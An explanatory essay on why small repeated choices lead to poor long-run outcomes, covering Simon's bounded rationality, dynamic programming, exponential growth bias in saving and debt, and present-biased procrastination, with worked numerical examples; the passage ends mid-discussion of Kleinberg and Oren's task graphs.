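# How many small choices add up to results people did not foresee: bounded rationality and long horizons

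## Why small choices over a long time are hard to reason about

Savings, debts, body weight, health and skill mostly result from thousands of choices that each hardly matter. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked why people so often end up with totals they say they would not have chosen. Much of their work starts from bounded rationality, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that people have limited information, time and ability to calculate, so they cannot calculate the best option. These limits matter more as the horizon lengthens, whether that means how far ahead a person looks or how long the consequences of a choice last.

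A person who saves $1,000 at the end of every year for 40 years at a steady 7% return ends with about $199,600. Someone who starts ten years later and saves the same amount each year for 30 years ends with about $94,500. The late starter deposits only $10,000 less but ends with about $105,000 less. The early starter's first deposit alone grows to about $14,000, while the last is still $1,000.

Savers cannot see this from the act of saving, because the sacrifice is $1,000 each time. Skipping a year doesn't look serious either, since missing any single year lowers the early starter's final sum by at most 7%, but skipping the first ten years cuts it by more than half.

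### Three ways small choices build up

In the simplest case, the effects of small choices add up. Five dollars a day on coffee and snacks comes to $73,000 over 40 years, whatever the order of the purchases. Calories work roughly this way over short periods. The arithmetic is easy, but people make the purchases one at a time and see the total only if they decide to add it up.

Savings and debt compound because interest builds on earlier interest, so the timing of a choice matters as well as its size. The early starter's $199,600 consists of $40,000 in deposits, $54,600 in interest on those deposits, and $105,000 in interest on earlier interest. A saver who leaves out that last part expects less than half of the true sum, which is an extreme case of what researchers call exponential growth bias. Unpaid debt grows the same way, so $1,000 owed at 20% a year becomes about $2,070 after four years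 and about $6,190 after ten.

With habits, skills and tolerance, a choice now changes the value of later choices. An hour of piano practice makes the next hour more rewarding, while regular drinking makes each drink less rewarding. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) argued that "distributed choices", which are spread over a period of time, can be predictably worse than they need to be, judged by the person's own preferences. Examples include how often to exercise, how hard to work as a freelancer, and how much to save or spend on lottery tickets.

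A recent study of cigarette purchases shows how strong the effect can be. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Ho (2026) used the purchase records of more than 10,000 smokers at 121 convenience stores and compared smokers with different exposure to discounts such as a dollar off two packs. Buying an extra pack because of a discount led smokers to raise their daily smoking by 35%, an increase that the price of the pack did not reflect. Many of the smokers passed up these discounts and kept buying single packs, although they took up multi-unit offers on other goods at ordinary rates. This suggests that at least some of them knew an extra pack would lead them to smoke more.

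### What a full solution takes

One way to find the best long run of choices is to list every possible sequence, compute what each returns, and take the highest. The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked out the theory of such problems in the 1950s, described this as the classical method in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) and remarked that it is often impractical. One yes-or-no choice a day for thirty days makes 2^30 sequences, about 1.07 billion. Checking them all at one per second would take 34 years. Forty years of monthly yes-or-no choices make 2^480 sequences, a number with 145 digits.

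Thirty yes-or-no choices can be made in about a billion different sequences, but how hard they are to reason about depends on how the choices combine. If they are all the same size and simply add up, there are only 31 possible totals. If they are deposits that compound at a known rate, each has its own multiplier, so a saver can work out how much money each deposit will add without considering the others. The number of sequences matters most when an early choice changes the value of a later one, because then no choice has a definite value until the person knows what will follow it.

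Bellman's method works backwards from the end, which avoids comparing every possible sequence of decisions. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best available from the situation it produced. The whole sequence therefore need not be settled at once. Bellman (1956) summarizes the method in *Dynamic Programming* as finding the best decision at each stage in terms of the current situation.

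Suppose the only thing about the past that matters over the thirty days is how many times the person has said yes. On day 30 that count can be anything from 0 to 29, so the person compares yes with no in 30 cases. On day 29 there are 29 cases, and the person makes the same comparison in each, using the day-30 answers to value what comes next. Working back to day 1 this way takes 465 comparisons, rather than an evaluation of each of the billion or so possible sequences.

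Working backwards reduces the work only if the person knows how each choice alters later payoffs, knows what the final position is worth, and can sum up the past in a few quantities. Each further quantity multiplies the number of comparisons. Adding a measure of health with ten levels turns the 465 comparisons into 4,650, and adding a bank balance with a hundred levels turns those into 465,000. The method suits someone with a computer and a well-specified problem, but few people deciding whether to go to the gym have either.

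### Simon's case for "good enough"

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described what the classical theory requires of a person making a choice. The person must attach a payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs on one scale, and know which outcomes will follow each option, or at least their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they instead look at options one after another and take the first that meets their aspiration level, a standard for what counts as acceptable. He called this satisficing.

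Simon's example of a house seller shows how much calculation the shortcut avoids. Suppose that one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and that the seller cannot go back to a refused offer. On the last day the seller must take any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse $12,000, which raises the expected sale price to $16,000. On the first day the seller should accept only $18,000, because waiting is worth $16,000 on average. The logic is simple, but it requires the probabilities of every later offer, which Simon's ordinary seller does not know. This seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until an offer is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities.

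Simon gave several reasons why choosing an option that is good enough might be sensible as well as common. Options often arrive one at a time, so there is nothing to compare side by side. Where extra money adds less and less satisfaction, sorting options into acceptable and unacceptable can be a fair approximation to a finer scale. Many goals also lack a common measure, so someone choosing between two jobs has to weigh salary against climate and prestige. The standard for what is acceptable rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which usually keeps the search from going on forever.

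Simon also tried the idea on chess. A middle-game position has about 10^24 legal variations over the next sixteen moves. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. He acknowledged that this was a rough estimate from two positions. The paper as a whole rests on what he called casual empiricism. It shows that a procedure that takes little computation could work, but not how often people use one.

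A short section near the end of the paper is the most relevant to long horizons. In it, Simon considered payoffs that depend on earlier choices, and concluded that choosing a strategy for the whole sequence in advance would quickly require more computation than a person can do. As a compromise, he suggested judging each choice by its immediate payoff and by the position it leaves you in for later choices. A shopper using this rule asks how much the purchase is worth now and how much the smaller bank balance is worth. The purchase's immediate worth is easy to feel, but the worth of the balance has to reflect all the later effects of having less money. Most of the rival explanations of bad long-run results are different accounts of how people estimate the worth of that balance.

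An economist might reply that satisficing is just optimizing with the effort of thinking included. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, for example, a buyer keeps looking until another look costs more than it is likely to gain. Simon (1978) answered in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the buyer would then have to estimate the costs and returns of searching, in a situation already too complicated to calculate. He acknowledged, though, that an aspiration level that adapts over time might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search.

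Milton Friedman objected that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose, however unrealistic its picture of the chooser. Simon replied that researchers can observe decisions directly and need not wait for aggregate results. Those results are also a poor test of how people decide. Simon quoted Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, as saying that demand curves slope downward under many decision rules, including irrational ones. Small choices are hard to study for the same reason. A low savings balance could belong to a careful planner who cares little about old age or to someone who never planned at all.

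The cognitive limits Simon described are not enough to predict which way people will err. A simple rule could just as well make someone save too much as too little. Weber and Johnson (2016), in *Can we think of the future?*, argue that people give too much attention to near goals and constraints because attention is scarce and immediate survival comes before any distant goal. They call this cognitive myopia. The explanation is plausible, but it concerns only where attention goes, and a person may think carefully about the future and still choose the present.

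### Exponential discounting and plans that hold

Economists usually value the future with exponential discounting, in which a benefit loses the same proportion of its value for each period of delay. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937. If u(c) is the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in a period, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, the value today of a whole plan is

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + u(c₃)/(1 + ρ)³ + …

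Suppose the discount rate ρ is 10% a year and a person must choose between 100 units of satisfaction in year 5 and 115 units in year 6. Today these are worth 62.1 and 64.9, so the person plans to wait. When year 5 arrives, the 100 units count in full and the 115 units, still a year away, are worth 104.5. Both values have grown by the same factor, so the person still prefers to wait.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the discount depends only on how far away a date is, a person's plans stay consistent over time if and only if the discount rate is constant. In his example, with a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who divides spending between the two years in 1956 will confirm the division a year later. With any other pattern, the relative weight of two dates shifts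 as they approach, and the person may abandon a plan although nothing unexpected has happened. The best-known case is present bias, or putting extra weight on whatever happens now over everything later.

People can stick to their plans without being patient. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit 40 years away counts for about one forty-fifth as much as the same benefit today. Someone with that rate may plan to save almost nothing, follow the plan exactly, and regret it at 70.

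Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a discounted sum of utility. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, the model won out because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula, not because evidence supported it. They also point out that, under the model, someone who can pay $5,000 now to receive $10,000 in five years is supposed to work out how the deal would change consumption in every later period, then compare the best plan with the deal to the best plan without it. People may have no such plan, or may be unable or unwilling to redo it for every offer. So the standard model requires the kind of calculation that Simon thought people could not do.

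### The explanations that compete

There are several possible explanations for why small choices lead to poor long-run results. One is that people misjudge growth and accumulation, so they choose sensibly based on a wrong forecast. Another is that they forecast well enough but give too much weight to the present, and break their own plans. They may also judge each choice by itself. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) calls this narrow bracketing, and contrasts it with broad bracketing, in which a person assesses the consequences of many choices together. A short horizon may also be reasonable, if the benefit of looking further ahead doesn't justify the time and effort. Some philosophers hold that every step can be reasonable and the sequence still bad, because someone who prefers each step to the one before may still not prefer the last to the first. Finally, the problem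 may lie in how decisions are divided up, if people face a large question only as a series of small ones and nobody ever considers it as a whole.

Nearly all of these explanations are consistent with a small pension or a large debt, so the evidence has to come from questions on which they differ. One is whether people see the total. If they do and still choose the same way, better arithmetic will not help them. Another is whether people foresee their own later choices, since only those who do would see a reason to pay to have some options removed. A third is which remedies last. Correcting a wrong forecast might need doing only once, but the temptation to favor the present returns every day, and a remedy that works for a year may have worn off long before the fortieth deposit.

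## The view that people misjudge growth and accumulation

The simplest explanation for a small pension is that the saver misjudged how savings grow. Someone who expects 40 years of deposits to come to less than half their actual total may put off saving without any weakness of will, because they underestimate how much they lose by waiting. If the same person owed money at 20% interest, they would underestimate how fast the debt grows and feel little urgency to repay it.

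People usually guess too low when they estimate compound growth, a tendency called exponential growth bias. This is more specific than Simon's point about limited calculation, which leaves open which way people will err. The gap widens with the time horizon, so the error is largest in decisions that span decades. Even some people who can explain compound interest correctly and have a calculator at hand make this error.

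### A person who compounds part of the interest

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, reduce the error to one number, α (alpha), which measures how accurately a person perceives growth. The person acts as if a fraction α of the interest went on to earn interest while the rest sat under a mattress. After n periods at interest rate i, he or she expects one dollar to have become

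(1 + αi)ⁿ + (1 − α) × i × n

When α = 1, the second term is zero and the first is the ordinary compound formula, (1 + i)ⁿ. When α = 0, the first term is 1 and the total is 1 + i × n, which is simple interest. If the rate varies, the first term becomes the product of a factor (1 + αi) for each period, and the second uses the sum of the rates. For a single period the answer is correct for any α, because the mistake concerns interest on interest and the first period has none.

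At α = 0, the saver who puts away $1,000 a year at 7% expects $94,600 after 40 years, when the actual total is $199,600. The same saver expects $60,450 after 30 years, and so thinks that starting ten years late would cost about $34,000. The true cost is about $105,000. Getting halfway to the right formula helps little. At α = 0.53, the median that Levy and Tasoff later measured, the saver expects about $114,400 after 40 years, which makes up less than a fifth of the shortfall, and still puts the cost of waiting at about $47,000.

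A low forecast does not always lead to low saving. A person at α = 0 who is determined to retire with $199,600 would save $2,110 a year, more than twice what is needed. Levy and Tasoff reply that most people's income lies ahead of them, and someone who underestimates growth also overvalues money that arrives late. At 9%, $237 due in ten years is worth $100 today, but a person at α = 0 would value it at about $125. Young workers therefore feel richer than they are and spend accordingly. In Levy and Tasoff's calculation, a worker who earns the median wage from 20 to 65 and lives to 78 spends too much at 20, provided they do not plan to spend less as they age. The calculation leaves out risk and assumes that people can borrow and save freely at 5% above inflation, which few 20-year-olds can.

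The bias also makes people revise their plans, even if they discount at a constant rate, because someone who neglects compounding is surprised by their account balance every year. Savers find more than they expected and raise their planned spending, while debtors find they owe more and have to cut back. Present bias instead leads both groups to spend sooner.

### How common the error is

Levy and Tasoff measured α in 569 members of a survey firm's US panel, recruited to represent the population. In a typical question, one asset started at $100 and grew by 10% a period, while another did not grow. Participants had to say what the second must be worth to equal the first after 20 periods. The right answer is $673, and a person at α = 0 would say $300. Participants had a week to answer at home, could use any help they liked, and earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy.

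A third of respondents had an α of exactly zero, and only 4% were completely right. About three-quarters answered the one-period question correctly, so most understood what an interest rate is. Neither age nor education predicted α. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, though they may already have been better at this.

Levy and Tasoff also had financial records for 296 of the participants. A fully accurate person held between 55% and 90% more in assets than a fully biased one of similar income, age and education. They caution that this is a correlation, and managing money may well teach people about compounding. They estimate a more modest loss from the bias, roughly 2–5% of lifetime wealth for the median American. The error is also small over short spans. At 5% growth per period over 20 periods, even a fully biased person (α = 0) underestimates the total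 by only 25%.

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman had already linked the bias to household finances in 2009, using US survey data from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked how much a buyer would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A respondent might say $1,200 and 20%. The true rate is then 35%, because the buyer repays part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. About 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low. Levy and Tasoff report that those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, lower savings rates and lower net worth, but no more long-term debt. In later work, Stango and Zinman found that the gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed once the law required lenders to disclose the annual rate and regulators enforced it, so lenders had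 apparently been charging more biased borrowers higher rates.

However, the survey questions may not measure exponential growth bias. McKenzie and Liersch, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, note that forgetting that a loan's principal shrinks each month is a different mistake from failing to appreciate compounding. The link to household finances looks solid, but it may reflect poor financial arithmetic in general.

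### Deposits that people fail to add up

To test savers' understanding directly, McKenzie and Liersch's first experiment had 99 students at the University of California, San Diego, estimate what monthly deposits would come to after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. Deposits of $400 a month at 10% annual interest grow to about $2.3 million after 40 years, but the students' median estimate was $223,000. The half who were told to use a calculator had a median of $211,200.

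Most of the calculator group had added up the deposits and then applied the 10% once. This underestimates the balance by much more than ignoring compounding does, because it also ignores that early deposits earn interest for longer. A person at α = 0, who credits every deposit with simple interest for each year it sits in the account, would have expected about $586,000.

In the second experiment, 100 students compared Alan, who saves $100 a month for 40 years, with Bill, who waits 20 years and then saves $300 a month. At 10% interest Alan ends with $584,222 and Bill with $226,809, but only 30% of the students thought Alan would have more. Their most common estimate of what Bill would need to save to match Alan was $200 a month, because they reasoned that he had half the time. The correct figure is $773 at 10% and $365 at 5%, but the typical answer was the same at both rates. Just over a third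 of the students could explain compound interest correctly, and they estimated Bill's deposits no more accurately than the rest.

People seem to underestimate the growth of yearly deposits more than that of a lump sum. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, compared the two. Its first participants were 77 people from the Dublin area who had volunteered for a television programme about money. For a single €1,000 at 5%, their median guess of the value after 20 years was 84% of the correct amount. For €1,000 every year, the median was 60% after 20 years and 34% after 40.

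The correct sum after 40 years is €126,840, but the median person expected about €43,000, when the deposits alone come to €40,000. A quarter of the answers were around €24,000 or less, well below the total deposits. Levy and Tasoff found the same error in a separate set of questions on regular contributions, where a third of the answers were smaller than the total contributions.

Thirty-nine people at a conference on economics and psychology answered the same two questions for a 30-year period, with 30 seconds and no calculators. Their median answers were 4% too high for the lump sum and 8% too high for the regular deposits, so the group as a whole did not underestimate. Individual answers were often far off, and the middle half for the lump sum ranged from 58% of the correct amount to almost four times it. The medians fit poorly with *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the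 protocol for a systematic review, which lists people with advanced mathematical education among those who show the bias. Possibly people are protected by a habit of correcting upwards for compounding, which economists acquire at work but mathematicians may not.

People misjudge accumulation even when nothing compounds. Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman (2009) studied this in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* Their best-known task shows a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute, and asks when the store held the most people. The store was fullest when departures overtook arrivals. Many educated adults instead choose a moment when a flow peaked, as if the stock (the number of people inside) had to follow the shape of the flow. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, and found that neither trouble reading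 graphs nor lack of motivation explains it.

A household that borrows $500 in January, $300 in February and $100 in March can make this mistake. Its borrowing falls each month, which feels like progress, but its debt is still rising and has reached $900. Someone with α = 1 could make the same error, so a low α cannot fully explain how people misjudge long-run totals.

### The 1975 experiment

Research on the bias began outside finance. In 1975 the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series of exponentially growing numbers by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% gave less than half of the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* describes the formula Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed, in which people continue the series at a constant rate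 but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. At one-fifth of the exponent, a quantity that multiplies by 2.72 at every step seems to multiply by about 1.22. Over five steps, the real quantity grows 148-fold and the imagined one less than threefold.

Researchers cited these figures for almost fifty years. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the legal scholar Hamann (2022) re-examined the study and judged it "seriously flawed", though its citations were still increasing. He argued that experienced researchers can underestimate exponential dynamics too. The 1975 percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the error.

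The direction of the error does not depend on the 1975 results. Levy and Tasoff, McKenzie and Liersch, and the Irish team all collected their own data and told participants the growth rate, so participants did not have to infer it from a few numbers. These studies also found smaller errors than those of 1975, at least for a single sum at ordinary interest rates.

The formula has held up less well than the general finding that people underestimate growth. It implies that they do so even over one period, but most of Levy and Tasoff's participants got one period exactly right. Researchers had disagreed about the mental process much earlier. Keren, a psychologist who had worked with the 1975 model, wrote that the underestimation was well documented but the computation behind it was not. He thought people see that a series is exponential but misjudge its rate, while his critic Jones thought they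 fit a polynomial curve instead.

The follow-up studies also help show what makes the task hard. Extra data points did not improve people's guesses, but inverting the series did. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people who saw falling numbers made much smaller errors than people who saw rising ones.

### Growth rates, doubling times and graphs

The bias also appeared during the coronavirus pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They treated the growth as roughly linear, even though it had already happened. Correcting the error raised support for social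 distancing, which is some evidence that a mistaken forecast changes what people are willing to do.

People's answers depend heavily on how a question expresses growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group was given the daily growth rate of an infection and another was given its doubling time. Both groups started from 974 cases and looked 30 days ahead. About 110 people answered each version of each question.

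| Question | Median answer, given a growth rate | Median answer, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases after slow spread (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 5,000 (correct: 12,923) | 15,000 (correct: 13,105) |
| Cases after fast spread (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 15,000 (correct: 999,253) | 256,000 (correct: 997,376) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast spread to the slow one | 8,600 (correct: 986,330) | 82,000 (correct: 984,271) |

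At 26% a day, growth without compounding would give about 8,600 cases, so the median answer of 15,000 is far closer to that figure than to the true one. People get much nearer when growth is given as a doubling time, since they can count ten doublings, but 67% of the doubling-time group were still biased on the fast-spread question, against 90% of the other group. The question about cases avoided was the hardest in either format. It is also the closest to a saver's question about waiting, because both require finding the difference between two growth paths.

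Knowing about the bias did not stop people from showing it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that between 83% and 91% of people asked to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Confidence in one's own arithmetic seems to be a separate problem. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that how much people would pay for help with the calculations had little to do with how much it helped.

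Savers can also estimate growth with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the interest rate to give the approximate number of years money takes to double. At 7%, it doubles about every ten years. The 40-year saver's first deposit has 39 years to grow, a little under four doublings. Four doublings would turn $1,000 into $16,000, and the actual figure is about $14,000. The rule works for one deposit at a time, and McKenzie and Liersch note that no equally simple rule exists for a series of deposits.

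Graphs can help people judge growth, but they may also mislead. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but had trouble with exponential curves. A logarithmic scale turns such a curve into a straight line by giving each tenfold increase the same height. Psychologists at Salzburg found that logarithmic graphs can convey growth understandably, according to the University of Salzburg's *COVID-19. How to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth* (2021). But Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper* (2020) reports that other researchers speculated that logarithmic charts in the media had been counterproductive because they made exponential growth look linear. Both could be right if a straight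 line makes a trend easier to extend and also less alarming.

### Teaching people about compounding

If people misjudge growth because they get the arithmetic wrong, showing them the correct arithmetic should fix the problem. Levy and Tasoff tried the simplest version of this by giving 185 participants a graph under each question that plotted the growth of $100 over any period the participant chose. Their answers were no different from those of the 384 participants who had no graph.

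McKenzie and Liersch had more success with a similar graph, perhaps because they made people work with it. Their third experiment divided 276 students into three groups. The first saw a graph of how monthly savings grow over 40 years and answered questions that drew attention to how much more 40 years yields than 20. The second saw the same graph but answered questions about the effect of doubling the deposit, and the third saw no graph. Afterwards, 52% of the first group, 42% of the second and 34% of the third knew that Alan would end up with more than Bill. Motivation to save rose most in the first group. Even in that group, the median estimate of what Bill would need was $325 a month, when the correct figure was $773.

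The experiment also bears on the worry that people with a fixed savings target might save less once they learn that money grows faster than they thought. In the first experiment, at least 80% of students had named monthly deposits larger than their own goal required, so there was room for such a drop. Interest in saving rose instead, and McKenzie and Liersch suggest that discovering the cost of waiting matters more to people than discovering that the goal is easier to reach.

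Their fourth experiment used 250 employees of a large US company. Some saw their current retirement balance (median $13,886), and the others saw a projection of it at age 65 (median $265,100). Of those who saw the projection, 41% became more interested in increasing their savings, compared with 27% of the others. However, the average rise in interest did not differ reliably between the groups, and the experiment measured interest rather than deposits. Later field trials with projected balances have examined what savers do. In a fifth experiment, again with students, drawing attention to the growth also raised motivation to save.

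Other lessons have had partial effects. McKenzie and Liersch cite a study by Eisenstein and Hoch in which teaching people the rule of 72 reduced their errors on single deposits. McGowan and colleagues describe a financial education programme in China that improved understanding of compound interest and raised later pension contributions. In their own later experiments, participants practised with a calculator designed to show the cost of delaying a pension. Practice reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and the reduction was mainly among people who had more education and no pension yet.

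*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that a short lesson on reading growth from graphs reduced people's errors on both ordinary and logarithmic scales. People with more mathematical education did no better than others before the lesson, but they learned more from it. If that holds for savings, teaching may widen the gap between people with more and less schooling, who start out equally biased according to Levy and Tasoff's evidence.

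## The view that people give too much weight to the present

Learning how compound interest works can help someone who underestimated it, but some people know what waiting costs and wait anyway. A worker may know that each year of delay makes the pension smaller, plan to start contributing next month, and still be putting it off a year later. Many economists and psychologists attribute this to present bias, because the sacrifice weighs more when it is due than when it was planned.

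### From Strotz to the beta-delta model

In the 1950s Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate keeps plans consistent, and in 1975 the psychologist George Ainslie argued that people's discount rates are not constant. He proposed hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) write in *Time's Influence*, a review of research on time and decisions, that Ainslie's evidence showed that discount rates fall over time and that people strongly prefer immediate rewards.

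In a common version of this view, a reward A that arrives after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose k is 0.25 a day and a person can have 100 in ten days or 150 in fourteen. Today the 100 is worth 28.6 and the 150 is worth 33.3, so the person plans to wait for the 150. On the tenth day the 100 is worth the full 100, while the 150 is four days away and worth 75, so the person now prefers the 100.

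Economists mostly use a simpler form. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson applied it in the 1990s to one person's choices over time. As Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, sets it out, the value today of a stream of satisfactions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

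Here δ (delta) plays the same role as 1/(1 + ρ) in Samuelson's formula. The new term, β (beta), lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight given to everything in the future. When β = 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. A lower β means a stronger present bias.

The markdown applies once, however long the delay. β reduces benefits five and six years away by the same fraction, so present bias has no effect on the choice between them until one of them arrives. In the earlier choice between 100 units of satisfaction in year 5 and 115 in year 6, with a discount rate of 10% a year and a β of 0.8, the two are worth 49.7 and 51.9 today, so the person plans to wait. In year 5 the 100 units count in full and the 115 are worth 83.6, so the person takes the 100. The person would keep to the plan only if the later benefit were more than 137.5.

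The same reversal occurs with unpleasant work. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of choosing between seven hours of a disagreeable job on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, nearly everyone would prefer the seven hours, but on April 1 most people would put the job off. With β = 0.8 and no other discounting, the eight hours then feel like 6.4.

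### Naive and sophisticated people

How much damage present bias does depends on whether people expect it. A naive person does not expect to be present-biased in the future, and so believes that tomorrow's choice will follow today's plan. A sophisticated person knows the bias will continue and plans around it. Strotz and Pollak each described these two assumptions, and O'Donoghue and Rabin later worked out how much the results depend on which one holds.

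Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort whenever a person does it, and each day of delay adds a later loss worth 2 units. The person has β = 0.8 and does not otherwise discount the future. Doing the task today counts as 10. Doing it tomorrow adds up to 12, all of it in the future, so it counts as 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The person therefore decides to do it tomorrow. The next day the choice is the same, because the 2 already lost is gone either way, and the person waits again. After 30 days the delays have added up to a loss of 60, and the task is still not done.

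Nobody would choose a 30-day delay at the outset. On the first day, it looks like 0.8 × 70 = 56, against 10 for acting at once. Even a two-day delay looks like 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. The naive person accepts a one-day delay thirty times, each time expecting to do the task the next day.

A sophisticated person with the same β would also like to wait one day, but sees that one day could turn into several. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows that such a person acts as soon as waiting would mean an intolerable delay. In this example, the person does the task today or tomorrow and loses at most 2.

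George Akerlof made the underlying argument in a lecture to economists, published as *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). He was interested in people who are nearly as intelligent and well-informed as the ones in economics textbooks. Each of their choices may be close to the best one, but the errors repeat and the small losses add up. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells his own example, a package he had to send. Every day other things seemed more pressing, and he resolved to send it the next day. Months later, a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

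In the worked example, the person gives up 2 a day for what feels like a gain of 0.4. With β = 0.8, a person will put off a cost of 10 only if a day's delay loses less than 2.5, a quarter of the cost. Present bias can therefore do only limited harm in one decision of this kind, and the loss becomes large only through repetition. This is why the idea matters so much for results that people reach through small choices.

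The example also avoids a common objection to calling such behaviour a mistake, which is that when a person's preferences differ from day to day, it is hard to say which day's preferences count. O'Donoghue and Rabin usually judge by what the person would want when looking at all the dates from a distance. That choice isn't needed here, because on every one of the 30 days the person would rather have done the task on the first day.

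If nothing changes, a naive person will put the task off for ever, not just for 30 days. O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artefact of their simple model, since tasks often have deadlines and people may notice that they keep breaking the same plan. But they suspect that people learn this slowly and do not apply the lesson to other tasks.

People who are only partially naive can also get stuck. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe them as expecting some present bias in future, but less than they will have. Suppose the person in the example, whose β is 0.8, expects it to be 0.82 from tomorrow. At 0.82, waiting a day still looks better than acting (9.84 against 10), so the person foresees further delay and acts in time. If the person expects 0.84 instead, waiting would look worse than acting (10.08 against 10), so the person expects to act tomorrow and keeps putting the task off without end.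 O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some set of tasks that the person will put off for ever.

### When knowing yourself makes things worse

Knowing about one's own present bias helps when the cost comes first, as with starting a pension or writing a report, but can hurt when the reward comes first. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with an example of four Saturdays at the cinema, where the films improve each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In one case, a person must miss one of the films to write a report. In the other, the person has a coupon for only one film. Both cases compare someone who foresees their bias with someone who does not, and both people have β = 0.5.

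| Situation | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must miss one film to write a report | Misses the film worth 3 | Misses the film worth 13 | Misses the film worth 5 |
| Can see only one film | Sees the film worth 13 | Sees the film worth 8 | Sees the film worth 3 |

The naive person keeps planning to write the report next Saturday, because missing a film then seems half as bad as missing one today, and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person foresees this and writes the report in the second week.

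With the coupon, the sophisticated person reasons backwards. On the third Saturday, they would choose the film worth 8 over the final and best film, which would feel worth only 6.5. Knowing they won't wait for the best film, they would choose the film worth 5 on the second Saturday, because the one worth 8 would feel worth only 4. On the first Saturday, then, they choose between a film worth 3 now and one that feels worth 2.5. They use the coupon at once, because if they resisted today they would only give in later. Someone with a little spare money might reason the same way and spend it now because they expect never to save it.

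O'Donoghue and Rabin proved the general result for tasks that people do exactly once. When costs are immediate, even a tiny present bias can severely harm naive people but not sophisticated ones, and when rewards are immediate, the reverse is true. In either case, the sophisticated person acts no later than the naive one. But when Cerrone and Lades tested this with a real task in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* (2017), the sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones.

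Having more options can make procrastination worse. Suppose joining a simple pension plan takes 10 units of effort and brings in 3 units a day for years. A person who weights the future at β = 0.8 compares 10 units of effort today with 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 for joining tomorrow, which includes the lost day of benefits, and so joins today. Now add a better plan that takes 30 units of effort to research and brings in 5 a day. Its long-run value is far higher, so the person intends to choose it. But doing the research takes 30 units today and seems to take only 0.8 × 35 = 28 if left until tomorrow, so the person puts it off every day. A naive person also ignores the simple plan, though it is still available, because they expect to research the better one tomorrow.

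O'Donoghue and Rabin think that American workers who would enrol at once in a workplace pension with a single fund may put off enrolling when they have to choose from a long list. They also found that people can procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones, because higher stakes lead them to plan a bigger effort, which is more tempting to postpone.

### Task graphs

The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren wanted to study all such situations at once. They represented a project as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, where each point is a stage of progress and each arrow is a step that takes some amount of effort. At every stage the person compares all the routes to the goal, counting the effort of the next step in full and multiplying the effort of everything after it by β. The person then takes one step along the route with the lowest total and repeats the calculation.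 The person is naive because they assume they will follow the plan in later steps.

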